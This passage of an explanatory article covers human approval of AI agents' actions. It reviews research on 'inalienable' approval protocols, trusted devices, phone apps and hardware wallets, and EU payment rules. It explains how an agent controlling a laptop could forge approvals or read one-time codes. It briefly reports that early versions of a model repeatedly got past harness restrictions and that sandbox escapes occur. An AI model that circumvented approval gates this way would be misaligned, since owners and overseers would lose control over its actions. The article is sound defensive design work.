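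But it achieves this by removing the human from nearly all approvals. The reviewer may decide well, but its approval isn't evidence that the owner agreed. OpenAI still tells users to stay present when Codex handles payments, passwords or security settings, and Anthropic says that no system is completely immune to attack.

The argument against relying on these layers is that the app rules, the list of always-allowed apps and the code that accepts an approval all belong to one harness, running in one account. A program that gained control of that account outside the sandbox could affect all of them at once. If three safeguards each missed one attack in ten and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past them all, but far more would get past safeguards that such a program could disable together. Breckenridge and colleagues object to harness-based gates for the same reason.

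How well the rules about windows protect the approval box depends on the agent's other tools. If the agent is confined to the screen tool, it can't easily reach the harness, and the rules work fairly well. If it can also run commands outside a sandbox, it can do most of what its owner can do on the laptop, and the rules hold only as long as it doesn't use that access to get around them. The sandbox and a separate Windows account are stronger protections because the operating system enforces them, but users can turn them off and they don't cover everything the agent does.

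The bank can't tell whether the owner tapped Approve on her phone, an automatic reviewer approved the payment, or the harness skipped the approval prompt, because the request to pay the flour mill looks the same in each case.

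## What must an approval channel have if the agent controls the whole computer?

To tell these cases apart, the bank would have to receive something that only the owner could have caused. Cryptographers have worked out when that is possible, assuming that someone else completely controls her laptop. Software on such a laptop can show her anything, read whatever she types and send messages in her name.

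### A person, a bank and a dishonest computer

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) studies this problem for online banking and internet voting. It models a human, a server, the human's computer and a trusted device as points in a graph, with arrows showing which can send messages to which. An attacker controls the computer. The human and the server have no direct link, so everything between them passes through the computer or the device. The human can read, compare and copy messages and make up random ones, but can't do cryptography in her head.

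The researchers checked every possible set of arrows to find which ones allow secure communication. They give protocols for the sets that do, and verify them with Tamarin, a program that searches protocols for attacks. They also prove that secure communication is impossible with the remaining sets.

If the human starts without a secret shared with the server and has no link to a trusted device, no protocol can let the server verify that a message came from her. No protocol can keep her message secret from the computer either.

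If the user has a device, the requirements depend on whether her message must be secret or only authentic, meaning that nobody else can have written or altered it. To send a secret message of her own, she must be able to enter it on the device, and the device needs a route to the server. Sending an authentic message requires less. There must be some route from her to the server, a link between her and the device in at least one direction, and a way for messages to enter and leave the device. An approval only has to be authentic, because the agent already knows which payment it asked for.

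One of their examples uses a device that has a small screen and shares a secret key with the server. At the bakery, it would work like this:

1. The owner types the payment into her laptop, which passes it to the device.
2. The device shows her the payment, along with a code calculated from the payment and the secret key.
3. If the payment is right, she types the code into the laptop.
4. The laptop sends both to the bank, which repeats the calculation and accepts the payment if the codes match.

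The laptop can read all of these messages, but without the key it can't calculate the code for a different payment. If the laptop sends the device the wrong payment, she sees it on the device's screen and doesn't copy the code.

A secret that the owner and the bank agreed on earlier can replace the device. Basin and colleagues also prove this, but consider it of marginal interest. She could use each secret only once and would normally read it from a printed sheet, which they count as a device. Some internet voting systems use such sheets, with a different random code for each candidate, so that the voter's computer can't change the vote to another candidate. That works for a short list of candidates, but the bank can't print a code for every payment the owner might make.

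An ordinary password doesn't help the bakery owner, because an agent that controls her laptop can read it as she types. *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange* (Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents logins that rely on calculations a person can do. If someone logs in from a compromised computer, her earlier and later sessions on uncompromised computers stay secure. This would protect a traveller who once used a hotel's computer, but it doesn't secure the bakery owner's sessions on the laptop she shares with her agent every day.

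### The model of inalienable approval

Breckenridge and colleagues apply the same kind of graph to approvals. They call an approval protocol *inalienable* if an agent can't remove the human from it, even after taking over her computer. Their model has a human, a *platform* (the computer that the agent controls) and a *service* that decides whether to act. It may also have a *trusted entity*, which is anything honest that the agent doesn't control, such as a phone, secure hardware attached to the platform, or a bank branch that the human visits in person.

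In the 2015 model, every link that didn't involve the compromised computer was secure, and the device could share keys with the server from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues make neither assumption, so they can ask how a bank could come to trust a device it has no record of. They give each link between the device and the human or the service one of four labels, depending on what the agent can do on that link.

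| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent insert its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The agent can also delay or drop messages on any of these channels, so a protocol can guarantee only that the service won't accept a false approval, not that a real one will arrive.

A protocol begins with enrolment, after which the service holds a key for checking approvals. Each later approval produces a proof for one message, such as "Pay the flour mill $1,240" with the account number. The protocol has to have two properties:

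- *Completeness*: if everyone follows the protocol and the human says yes, the service receives a proof that it accepts.
- *Approval-binding*: the agent can't produce a proof that the service accepts for a message unless the human received a request for that message and approved it.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A bank could reject every false approval by refusing all payments, or accept every real one by making all payments.

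Approval-binding has to hold however the agent behaves. Under the definition, the agent can start any number of requests, for any messages and in any order, and can choose which ones the human approves. So even if the human carelessly approves twenty payments, the agent can't use those approvals to make a twenty-first.

### Why the laptop alone isn't enough

In the simplest arrangement there is no trusted entity, and every message between the owner and the bank passes through her laptop. Breckenridge and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that no complete protocol can be approval-binding in this arrangement. They reason as follows:

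1. The protocol specifies what the owner sends in reply to each message, given her decision to approve or not.
2. The agent can therefore run a copy of her part on the laptop. It gives the copy every message meant for her and treats the copy's replies as hers.
3. The copy enrols with the bank in her place.
4. The agent starts a request for a payment and sets the copy's decision to yes.
5. The bank receives exactly what it would have received if the owner had said yes. Because the protocol is complete, the bank accepts.
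6. The real owner never saw the request, so the bank has accepted an approval that she didn't give.

The bank can't distinguish the owner from the copy because everything it knows about her came through the laptop. The proof doesn't depend on a flaw in any one product, so a longer passcode or better encryption between the laptop and the bank wouldn't change the result. The theorem holds even for an owner who could do cryptography in her head. The emailed passcodes in the wallet experiment are an example of this arrangement, because the agent could read the inbox where they arrived.

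The proof assumes that a program can carry out the owner's part. It would not cover a question that only people could answer, which is the idea behind a CAPTCHA, but agents are getting better at such puzzles.

### What a trusted device must be able to do

Adding a phone or another trusted device doesn't solve the problem by itself. According to Theorem 7, a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

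- **Condition (i):** the channel from the device to the human is confidential or secure, or the channel from the human to the device is authentic or secure.
- **Condition (ii):** the channel from the service to the device is confidential or secure, or the channel from the device to the service is authentic or secure.

The device must be able to show the owner something the agent can't read, or receive something from her that the agent can't fake. The device and the bank need the same kind of channel between them.

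If condition (i) fails, the agent can again run a copy of the owner, this time to answer the device. If condition (ii) fails, the agent can run a copy of the device. For example, the bank might enroll a key that the agent made on the laptop, and it would then accept approvals signed with that key even if the owner's real phone worked perfectly.

Designers can easily overlook condition (ii), because a phone in the owner's pocket looks separate from the laptop even if the bank can't recognise it. Attestation can meet the condition by letting the bank reject a key made on the laptop.

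One suitable channel on each side, working in one direction, is enough. Every other message can pass through the agent's laptop, including the signature that reaches the bank. The owner doesn't have to remember anything from one message to the next, and giving her greater abilities wouldn't relax the conditions.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient by constructing a protocol for each case. If the channel from the device to the bank is authentic, the device enrols by making a key pair and sending the bank the public key. If the channel from the bank to the device is confidential, the bank sends the device a temporary secret key, which the device uses to sign its new public key. The laptop can carry the signed key to the bank, but the agent can't substitute a key of its own because it never learns the temporary key.

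### Two ways to approve the flour mill's invoice

After enrolment, the owner can approve the payment by message or by code. Approving by message requires an authentic or secure channel from her to the device:

1. The bank sends the payment details to the laptop, which shows them to her.
2. If she agrees, she enters the details on the device.
3. The device signs them, and the laptop carries the signature to the bank.

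Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay a stranger but shows the owner the mill's invoice. She enters the mill's details, and the device signs them. The agent can't use that signature to approve the payment to the stranger, because the bank needs a signature on that payment's details.

Few people would want to retype an account number for every invoice. A device with a trustworthy screen can serve the same purpose by showing the payment and letting her confirm it with a button. A button alone isn't enough, because pressing it only means "yes" and she would have to rely on the laptop to tell her what she was approving.

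Approving by code requires a confidential or secure channel from the device to the owner:

1. The bank sends the payment details to the device through the laptop.
2. The device picks a new random code, stores it with the payment and shows her both.
3. If she agrees, she types the payment and the code into the laptop, which passes them to the device.
4. The device checks them against its record and signs the payment, and the laptop carries the signature to the bank.

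The agent can see the code once the user types it, but the code works only for the payment she has just approved, because the device stored the two together. If the agent had sent the device a payment to a stranger, she would have seen the stranger's details beside the code. The agent could also show her a false request with an invented code, but the device would have no record of that code.

The list of disqualifying weaknesses from Kodathala and colleagues rules out any answer that travels over a channel the agent can reach, which includes the owner's code in this protocol. Breckenridge and colleagues nevertheless prove the protocol safe in their model. The answer can pass through the laptop as long as the agent can't produce it without the owner or use it for anything else. A designer who applied the list literally would reject a sound protocol, although the mistake would be a cautious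 one.

Neither method checks the invoice itself. If a fraudster sent it, the owner could follow every step correctly and still pay him.

### When the owner wants the agent to approve

The owner might get tired of reaching for her phone and look for a way to let the agent answer approval requests for her. Breckenridge and colleagues call an approval scheme *weak* if it is secure only when she doesn't try this, and *strong* if it is secure even when she does. They consider two possible motives, laziness and a wish to blame the agent later for something she intended.

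For the strong form, the owner must be unable to export the signing key from her device, and the attestation has to confirm this to the bank. If she could export the key as a backup, she could copy it to the laptop, and the agent could then sign payments while she served customers. The bank couldn't tell the agent's signatures from hers, so she could deny approving any payment by saying the agent signed it.

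The model assumes the human is always honest, even though the theory also covers people who try to get around human approval. It does so because a human has taken part whenever she physically approves something, whatever her motives. The model represents her attempt to delegate approval as a weaker channel. For example, if she could have copied the key, a signature made with it no longer proves to the bank that the message came from the device.

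The weak form is enough for an owner who only wants protection from her agent's mistakes, since she has no reason to defeat it. A bank that has to decide who bears a loss needs the strong form, and a company with a legal duty to have people oversee its AI might need it too. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight without specifying what counts as evidence of it, and suggest proofs from a strong scheme could help.

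Even a strong scheme doesn't stop the owner from approving everything without reading it, although she can't then claim that the agent hijacked her approval. She could also hand the device to an employee, and only a biometric check at every approval would prevent that.

### What the proofs assume

The model assumes that the service is honest. The bank decides which actions need approval, enforces that decision and carries out exactly what the owner approved. This assumption is reasonable for a payment, but many of an agent's actions involve no outside service. If the agent tries to delete the bakery's recipes from the laptop, the laptop would have to block the deletion, but the agent controls the laptop. Protecting such files would require keeping them in a separate local service that is isolated from the agent. The theorem therefore offers little immediate help with most of a programming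 agent's requests.

The model also assumes perfect cryptography, in which nobody can forge a signature or guess a random value. A real six-digit code has only a million possibilities, so a device that allowed unlimited attempts would eventually accept a guess. Breckenridge and colleagues leave a probabilistic analysis to future work.

They also set aside the reuse of a proof. A valid proof for "Pay the flour mill $1,240" would still be valid next month unless the message includes a value used only once, such as a random number. The agent can also choose which genuine approvals to deliver. If the owner approved a payment and then its cancellation, the agent could deliver the first approval and withhold the second.

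The agent can't physically handle devices in this model. An owner who wanted to delegate approval could build a machine to press the button for her, but the researchers consider having to build one a significant barrier. She would also find it hard to claim that the agent had pressed a real button without her knowledge.

Enrolment is harder to get right because a real bank has many customers and must link the right device to each one. This problem doesn't arise in the model, which has only one human and one device. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling the device from a session that the owner logged in to before the agent controlled her computer, or having the device collect biometric information and share it with the bank. If the bank enrols the agent's key as the owner's, all its later checks will accept the agent's approvals as hers.

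Kodathala and colleagues found the same dependence in their own approval system. When they dropped the assumption that only the device's holder can enrol a user's first key, Tamarin found attacks on four guarantees it had verified under that assumption. Their system therefore accepts a user's first passkey only with a one-time token delivered over a separate channel.

Finally, the proofs assume that the human follows the protocol correctly, and they make no claim about whether she pays attention. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) examines what happens to login protocols when people make mistakes. Its "untrained" human knows nothing about the protocol and may follow any instruction from an attacker. Other modelled humans follow a few rules, such as typing a password only into a trusted device. Every protocol analysed worked for a human who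 made no errors, but Tamarin found numerous attacks once errors were possible. The human in the approval model answers requests as prescribed and ignores all other messages, so the proofs don't cover an owner whom the agent persuades to enrol a second phone.

### Is total compromise too pessimistic?

Most agents don't control the whole computer, so it is reasonable to question whether an approval must survive an attack that ordinary software usually prevents. Breckenridge and colleagues concede that software defences often work.

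An experiment by Kodathala and colleagues seems to support this doubt, but it didn't test attacks that compromise the computer's display. It compared approval on a phone with a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own computer. In tests with scripted attacks and simulated approvers, the two gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version let the approver allow similar actions in advance. As the researchers acknowledge, the local confirmation was bound to do as well as the phone because the display was never compromised. The experiment therefore shows that a second device adds little while the display is safe, but not how much it would add if the agent controlled the display.

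Breckenridge and colleagues defend their assumption by citing the sandbox escapes and language models' ability to find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview also repeatedly got past restrictions that their harness imposed.

This disagreement is about how much of the laptop to trust, which Theorem 4 can't settle. The theorem shows that an agent can forge approvals if it controls everything between the owner and the bank, but not that any particular agent has that much control. If Windows does keep the agent off the secure desktop, or a small hypervisor does take over the keyboard and screen, then part of the laptop is outside the agent's control and may be able to serve as the trusted entity.

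Any part we trust must still meet both conditions. A protected prompt that only the owner can answer could satisfy condition (i), but the bank would also need evidence that the answer came from that prompt. An ordinary approval box doesn't provide that evidence, even on a laptop that nobody has attacked.

Overestimating the agent's control is also safer than underestimating it. A protocol that is secure when the agent controls the whole laptop is still secure when it controls less, while an approval check that relies on a sandbox may fail if the sandbox does. The protocol requires a trusted device, some changes at the bank and an extra step for the owner. That seems worthwhile for a $1,240 payment to a new account, but probably not for an edit that she can undo.

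## Which codes, phones and security devices meet those conditions?

The bakery owner may already have something that could be her trusted device. Her phone receives text messages and can run an authenticator app, and she might keep a security key on her key ring. Breckenridge and colleagues rated ten options of this kind against the two conditions in their theorem. None of the codes and phone apps in everyday use met both conditions. Five options did, but four of them need special hardware and the fifth is the researchers' own prototype.

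### Screens, buttons and keys

The ratings depend on the device's display, its input and its signing key.

A display is *trusted* if the agent can't use it to show the owner a request that appears to come from the device. The screen of a separate hardware device qualifies, but a browser tab on the laptop doesn't, because the agent could copy the page exactly. A display is *private* if the agent can't read it. Phone screens often aren't private, because the accessibility services that agents use to operate phone apps can read any app's window.

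A trusted input is one that the agent can neither operate nor simulate. An ordinary touchscreen doesn't qualify, because accessibility services can tap the screen as well as read it. A phone's fingerprint sensor does qualify, because it sends its reading to secure hardware rather than to the operating system.

The link between the owner and her device is good enough in any of three cases:

- The screen is private, so the device can show her a code that the agent never sees.
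- The device has a trusted keypad, so she can enter the payment herself.
- The device has a trusted display and a trusted button, so she can read the payment and press yes.

A trusted button isn't enough by itself, and a trusted display isn't enough if the agent can read it and the only way to answer is a tap that software can simulate.

Both forms of approval need an attested key to link the device to the bank. The strong form, which holds even if the owner tries to let the agent approve for her, also needs a key that she can't extract. Attestation can't cover a secret that the bank made and sent to the device, which rules out many existing systems.

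| Option | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Key the owner can't extract | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text or email | No | No | No | No | Fails |
| Authenticator app | No | No | No | No | Fails |
| Push approval (Duo) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Fails |
| World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Ledger Nano X, key from recovery words | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
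| Ledger Nano X, built-in key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Flex or Stax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Countersign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

Several of the "yes" entries rest on favourable assumptions, particularly those for the phone apps.

### Codes by text, email and app

A code that arrives by text or email has none of the four properties. Senders are easy to fake, so the owner can't be sure a code came from her bank. She types it into the laptop, where the agent can see it. Her phone also holds no key that the bank could check. Circle's wallets used an emailed code, with the results described earlier.

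A code sent by text message may be no safer than one sent by email, because many people also read their texts on a computer. Konoth, van der Veen and Bos (2016), in *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication*, showed that synchronisation between phones and computers can let someone who controls the computer defeat codes sent to the phone. Phone-based codes depend on the two devices being separate, and the features that let people move easily between their devices had removed much of that separation. The concern in 2016 was malicious software on the computer. An AI agent has similar access when its owner lets it work on a laptop where her texts appear.

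An authenticator app, such as Google Authenticator, calculates a six-digit code from a secret it shares with the bank and either the current time or a counter, so the bank doesn't need to send the code in a message. The bank creates the secret and usually shows it to the customer as a QR code on her computer screen, so anything that can read the screen during setup could copy it.

Even if the agent never saw the secret, the code wouldn't show which payment the owner meant to approve. The app displays only digits, which are valid for any payment until they expire. The owner would read them from her phone and type them beside whatever description the laptop displayed.

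### Push approval and CIBA

Push approval sends the bank's request to an app on the owner's phone. The app can show "Pay the flour mill $1,240", and she approves with a tap or a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues chose Duo Mobile as their example because any service can use it to request approval for any action. Microsoft Authenticator and Okta Verify handle only sign-ins to their makers' own platforms.

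Duo doesn't publish the app's source code, so the researchers assumed that the app's signature covers the text on the screen and that the app signs only after a fingerprint or face scan. They also assumed that the bank had turned off Duo's alternatives, such as texted passcodes and phone calls. Under these favourable assumptions, Duo meets every condition except having an attested key. The code that activates the app appears on the computer, and outside developers have enrolled their own software in place of the real app. The bank therefore can't confirm that the key used to answer its requests is on the owner's phone.

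Recent Android versions of the app seem to send key attestation to Duo, but Duo's documentation doesn't cover whether it rejects keys that lack it. A bank that trusted Duo to do all the checking could get the strong form of security on Android, but not on iPhones, where Duo documents no key attestation. The bank would still receive only "allow" or "deny", with no evidence of attestation, which wouldn't prove anything to an auditor.

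Client-initiated backchannel authentication, or CIBA, is an open standard for sending such requests. A program that needs an approval contacts an identity provider directly, without going through the user's browser. The provider sends a request to the user's phone and, if she agrees, gives the program an access token, a piece of data that lets it perform the action. Auth0, a company that manages logins for other firms' software, offers CIBA to developers of agents and lets them attach the details of each action to the request.

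Kodathala and colleagues describe two limits of this arrangement. First, CIBA produces a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, rather than the user's signature on the details of the request. Second, those details come from the program requesting approval. If that program is the harness on the user's laptop, her phone may display text that the agent wrote, and the token then returns to the laptop. It would be much better for a separate server at the bank to supply the details.

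CIBA lets the identity provider choose how the phone recognises its user. One provider might use an attested key and a fingerprint, another a simple tap, and both could follow the standard. Knowing that a system uses CIBA is therefore not enough to tell whether it meets either of the two conditions.

### Security keys, hardware wallets and World ID

A security key such as a YubiKey is a small device that plugs into the computer or taps against it. It makes a signing key in secure hardware and never releases it, the manufacturer attests to this, and software can't press its button. But it doesn't meet all the conditions, because it has no screen and the owner has to rely on the laptop to show her what she is signing. This matters less when she signs in to a website, since her touch only has to mean that she wants to sign in there.

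The Wultra Talisman adds a screen and a keypad to the same idea. Banks and other businesses issue it to their customers. A payment would go as follows:

1. The bank puts the payment details into the challenge that it sends for signing.
2. The Talisman shows the details on its own screen.
3. The owner checks them and enters her PIN on the device's keypad.
4. The device signs the details it displayed, along with a random value that makes the approval unique.

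The agent can carry the messages in both directions, but it can't alter the screen or press the keys.

Ledger's hardware wallets, sold mainly to protect cryptocurrency, can also meet the conditions. They contain a secure element, a chip designed to resist tampering. On the Flex and Stax, this chip controls the touchscreen directly, so the owner could type payment details on the device. On the Nano X, a second chip runs the screen and buttons, and the secure element checks that chip's software every time the device starts. The ratings describe what the hardware could do, but somebody would have to write a Ledger app for approving agents' actions, because the existing apps don't do this.

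The Nano X appears twice in the table because it can hold two kinds of key. Most wallet apps derive their keys from a list of recovery words, which the owner writes down in case she loses the device. She could also enter those words into software on her laptop and let the agent sign from then on, so with these keys the device provides only the weak form of security. A key that never leaves the secure element avoids this problem but has no backup.

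The protection World's app provides can depend on optional settings. An earlier objection to World's package for approving agents' actions was that it displays a description written by the agent. The app itself can display the service's own description instead, if the service has registered it in advance. Each registration covers only one fixed action, so the bank would need a new one for every combination of payee and amount. The app can also attach evidence that its key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine phone, but many services accept proofs without that evidence.

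Breckenridge and colleagues found that the app has both features but failed it on how it takes the user's input. The user normally confirms with a tap. The app can also ask for a live selfie, but the proof sent to the service doesn't show whether it did that check. A draft change to World's protocol would have the phone's hardware sign a record of the check. If a service required both that record and the evidence about the app, the researchers think World could reach the strong form for registered actions.

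### Countersign

Of the options that reached the strong form, only Countersign runs on a phone that the owner may already have. Breckenridge and colleagues built it for Android and iPhone from features that any app can use. Its core is small, at about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app.

Setting it up on Android takes four steps:

1. The bank sends the app a random challenge.
2. The app has the phone create a signing key in secure hardware. This is a dedicated chip if the phone has one, or else the *trusted execution environment*, a part of the main processor that the operating system can't reach into. The hardware will use the key only after a fingerprint or face scan, and requires a new scan each time.
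3. The app sends the bank the public key, the hardware's attestation, and a signed verdict from Google's Play Integrity service.
4. The bank checks that the attestation leads back to Google, that the key has the right restrictions, and that the verdict answers its own challenge.

The Play Integrity verdict confirms that the app matches the version in Google's store and that the phone has an unmodified system with recent security updates.

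The iPhone version needs two keys. Apple's App Attest service certifies that the first belongs to a genuine copy of the app, but that key can't require a face or fingerprint scan. The app therefore uses the Secure Enclave, a separate security component in Apple's chips, to create a second key that can require a scan. The app signs the public half of the second key with the first, and the bank checks both that signature and Apple's certification of the first key.

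After setup, both versions approve a payment the same way. The app displays the bank's request, the owner reads it and scans her finger or face, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. The Android app blocks other apps from drawing over the request and checks that nothing covers it at the moment of approval. iPhones don't let apps draw over one another.

The scan also gives some protection if an agent gets access to the phone. Codex, for instance, can operate a Mac app that mirrors an iPhone. An agent with such access could read the request and tap on the screen, but it couldn't supply a fingerprint.

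Countersign depends heavily on the phone's operating system to display the right text. The security hardware records that the owner scanned her finger, but not what the screen showed. An attacker who took over the operating system could show her the flour mill's payment and get her approval for a different one.

The bank has less protection against this on an iPhone. Play Integrity gives it some evidence about an Android phone's system, but App Attest doesn't show whether someone has jailbroken an iPhone (removed Apple's restrictions). Android's attestation also covers the rule that every signature needs a scan, while on an iPhone the bank relies on the app to report that rule correctly.

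The evidence can also be out of date. On Android, Countersign requests a new Play Integrity verdict for every approval, but the phone checks its system only at startup, so a later compromise could go unnoticed until the next restart. On an iPhone, the check isn't repeated after setup.

Breckenridge and colleagues say they credit a device only with properties that a service can verify. Applied strictly, that rule would count against the iPhone version, because the bank has to assume that the operating system is intact. That assumption is reasonable when the owner wants protection from her agent. It is harder to accept in the strong form, where she may be trying to hand over her approval and so have a motive to tamper with her phone.

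The bank must also trust Google and Apple. An outage at either company would stop new customers from enrolling, whereas a hardware wallet needs its manufacturer's signature only once, at the factory.

The prototype also doesn't yet provide a way to recover from a lost phone. The key can't leave the phone in a usable form, so the owner would have to go through something like enrolment again, either to create a new key or to restore an encrypted copy held by the bank. The bank would need to be sure that it was dealing with her and not with her agent. If it checked by emailing a code, an agent that could read her inbox could claim to have lost the phone and bypass the hardware protection. Existing approval apps often have fallbacks like this, which are convenient for someone locked out of an account.

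### Android Protected Confirmation

Google once offered a way to approve actions without relying on the phone's operating system. Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a feature, available to supported phones since Android 9, that moves the approval screen into the trusted execution environment. It is designed to work even if an attacker has compromised the kernel, the core of the operating system.

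Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*, a guide for app developers, sets out the process. In the bakery's case it would look like this:

1. The bank's app creates a signing key that works only after a protected confirmation, and enrols it with the bank along with its attestation.
2. For each payment, the bank supplies a random value.
3. The protected screen shows the owner a short statement, such as "Pay the flour mill $1,240?"
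4. If she agrees, the app receives a block of data containing the statement she saw and the random value. The app signs it with the key and sends it to the bank.
5. The bank checks the signature, the key's restrictions, the random value and the statement.

The app can attach extra data that the owner doesn't see. Google warns that the bank must never assume this data matches the statement, because she confirmed only the words on the screen. Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, the technical reference for the feature, recommends that the bank generate its own copy of the statement and compare it with the one she confirmed.

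Phone makers have to meet several requirements to make an approval trustworthy, according to the Android Open Source Project. No component that the kernel controls may be able to drive the wire to the confirmation button. The confirmation screen must ignore all input for at least one second after it appears, so that someone already tapping doesn't approve by accident. If the entire statement doesn't fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the transaction. The screen doesn't rotate, because a compromised system could use rotation to put the buttons in misleading places. Screen-sharing software can't show or answer the prompt, which would prevent an agent that controls the phone remotely from approving.

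Few phones ever had the feature. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that Google was testing it on its Pixel 6 and Pixel 7 phones in April 2023 and that it had hardly spread beyond Google's own models. That December, Google's engineers moved to retire it.

The Android Open Source Project's change note, *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, gives two reasons for the deprecation. Phone makers had no common screen software for the trusted execution environment, so each had to write and maintain its own, which was expensive. App developers had also shown little interest, because Android already offered keys that require a fingerprint or PIN. The engineers acknowledged that such keys are "less secure than Trusted UI", but far more phones have them. A companion note, reproduced in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android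 Protected Confirmation*, adds that Google was exploring alternatives that phone makers could afford.

The feature's status has since become unclear. OmniROM, an independent version of Android, also carries a later change, *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, which removed the retirement notice from part of the code to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". The February 2026 version of Google's technical reference had no such notice, and the contents page of Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) still lists Protected Confirmation. Breckenridge and colleagues treat it as deprecated but would otherwise have used it for Countersign's screen. An app has to check whether each phone supports the feature and needs another method for phones that don't.

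Another drawback of Protected Confirmation was that its prompt might not appear while accessibility services were running, according to Google's reference. An agent could use those services to read or operate the phone, but a blind owner may need one to hear what she is approving. A bank that relied on the protected screen alone could have left her unable to approve transactions.

### Apple's link from the button to the chip

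Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link between a button and the Secure Enclave that bypasses the operating system and the main processor. According to Apple, even software running in the kernel can't fake a press. Every iPhone since the iPhone X and every Mac with Apple silicon has this link, as do recent iPads, Apple Watches and the Vision Pro headset.

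People use this link when they double-press the side button to pay with Apple Pay on an iPhone with Face ID. On devices with Touch ID, a fingerprint scan serves the same purpose. The only other use Apple lists is pairing a Mac with a keyboard that has a fingerprint sensor.

Secure intent protects the owner's button press, but not the prompt that asks for it. The owner presses the button "when prompted by the user interface", and Apple's description doesn't include a separate protected screen for the prompt. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore get a real press by showing a false description, as can also happen with a touch on a security key. Protected Confirmation went further by covering the statement on the screen, the owner's answer and the connection between them.

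The link still helps on a phone that is otherwise intact, because it stops an agent that can only tap or send simulated input. It also means an Apple laptop already has an input that no agent can operate from software. But the laptop lacks an approval screen that the agent can't draw on, and a way to prove to the bank that the owner saw the right payment there.

### Does the second device matter?

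A hardware device costs money and a phone takes some effort to set up, so it matters how much either adds to a well-designed prompt on the laptop. In the comparison by Kodathala and colleagues, the phone and the laptop prompt gave the same result in 137 of 140 scenario cells. They also matched throughout a second set of tests based on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads.

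The three exceptions came from the phone version's "allow similar" option, in an attack where the agent tries to use an earlier permission for a new recipient. The option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the simulated approver checked the main fields, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because a careless yes to the first request also covered later ones. A laptop prompt could offer the same option, so these results are not evidence for or against the phone.

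To their credit, the researchers report that they found no difference. But their tests left the laptop's display intact, and a second device is meant to protect against an agent that can alter that display.

The phone keeps two advantages that the attack tests weren't designed to measure. It puts the decision where a compromised laptop can't reach it, and its signature lets other people check the approval later. Only the first advantage requires a second device. The researchers built the laptop version without signatures, but a laptop with a security chip could sign approvals too.

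The number of devices is therefore a poor guide to whether a setup meets the conditions. A security key is a second device but fails because it has no screen. A single laptop could pass if it had a screen and a button outside the operating system's control, and a chip that could attest to both. Until the owner has a laptop like that, her phone is the obvious separate screen to use. Kodathala and colleagues consider a second device worthwhile if the agent's computer may be compromised, or if someone else will need to see proof of the approval. A payment of $1,240 to an account she hasn't used before could easily meet both criteria.

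## How is an approval tied to the exact action that runs?

Suppose the bakery owner's phone meets both conditions, so her agent can neither read its screen nor answer for her. Her approval still protects her only if the phone shows the payment the bank is about to make and the bank then makes exactly that payment. Designers of electronic signatures call this requirement *what you see is what you sign*. Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the screen must faithfully show the content the person signs.

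The requirement is easy to break because a signature covers data that few people can read. Software has to turn that data into words and numbers, and if they are wrong, the person validly signs something she never saw. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the requirement fails whenever someone who benefits from a mismatch controls the display.

### The European rule for payments

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) turns the idea into law under the name *dynamic linking*. When a customer authenticates an online payment, the procedure generates an authentication code. The article has four requirements:

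1. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code must be specific to the amount and payee she agreed to.
3. The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to either must invalidate the code.

The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the customer's screen from tampering at every stage. Under Article 4, it may accept each code only once, and it must make codes impossible to forge or to derive from earlier ones.

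If the owner's bank followed this rule, her code for paying the flour mill $1,240 would stop working as soon as her agent changed the payee. A six-digit code from an authenticator app wouldn't meet the rule by itself.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that banks don't have to calculate the code on the customer's device, so a bank could calculate it on a server and send it to the customer with the payment details. An agent that could read the message could also enter the code. Article 9 addresses this problem separately by requiring the bank to reduce the risk from a compromised device when the customer authenticates on a general-purpose device such as a phone. The bank's measures must include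 separate secure environments for the software.

Banks may skip the code for some payments, such as those of up to €30, within certain limits, or those to someone on the customer's list of trusted payees. Changing the list requires authentication. If the owner put the mill on her list, her agent might be able to pay the mill any amount without a code.

Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. That suits payments, where those two details determine most of the possible harm. An email has direct and copied recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and an agent could do damage by changing any of them.

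### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Its wallet required at least three people to approve each transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the attackers altered what the signers saw, and the signers unknowingly authorised a different transaction.

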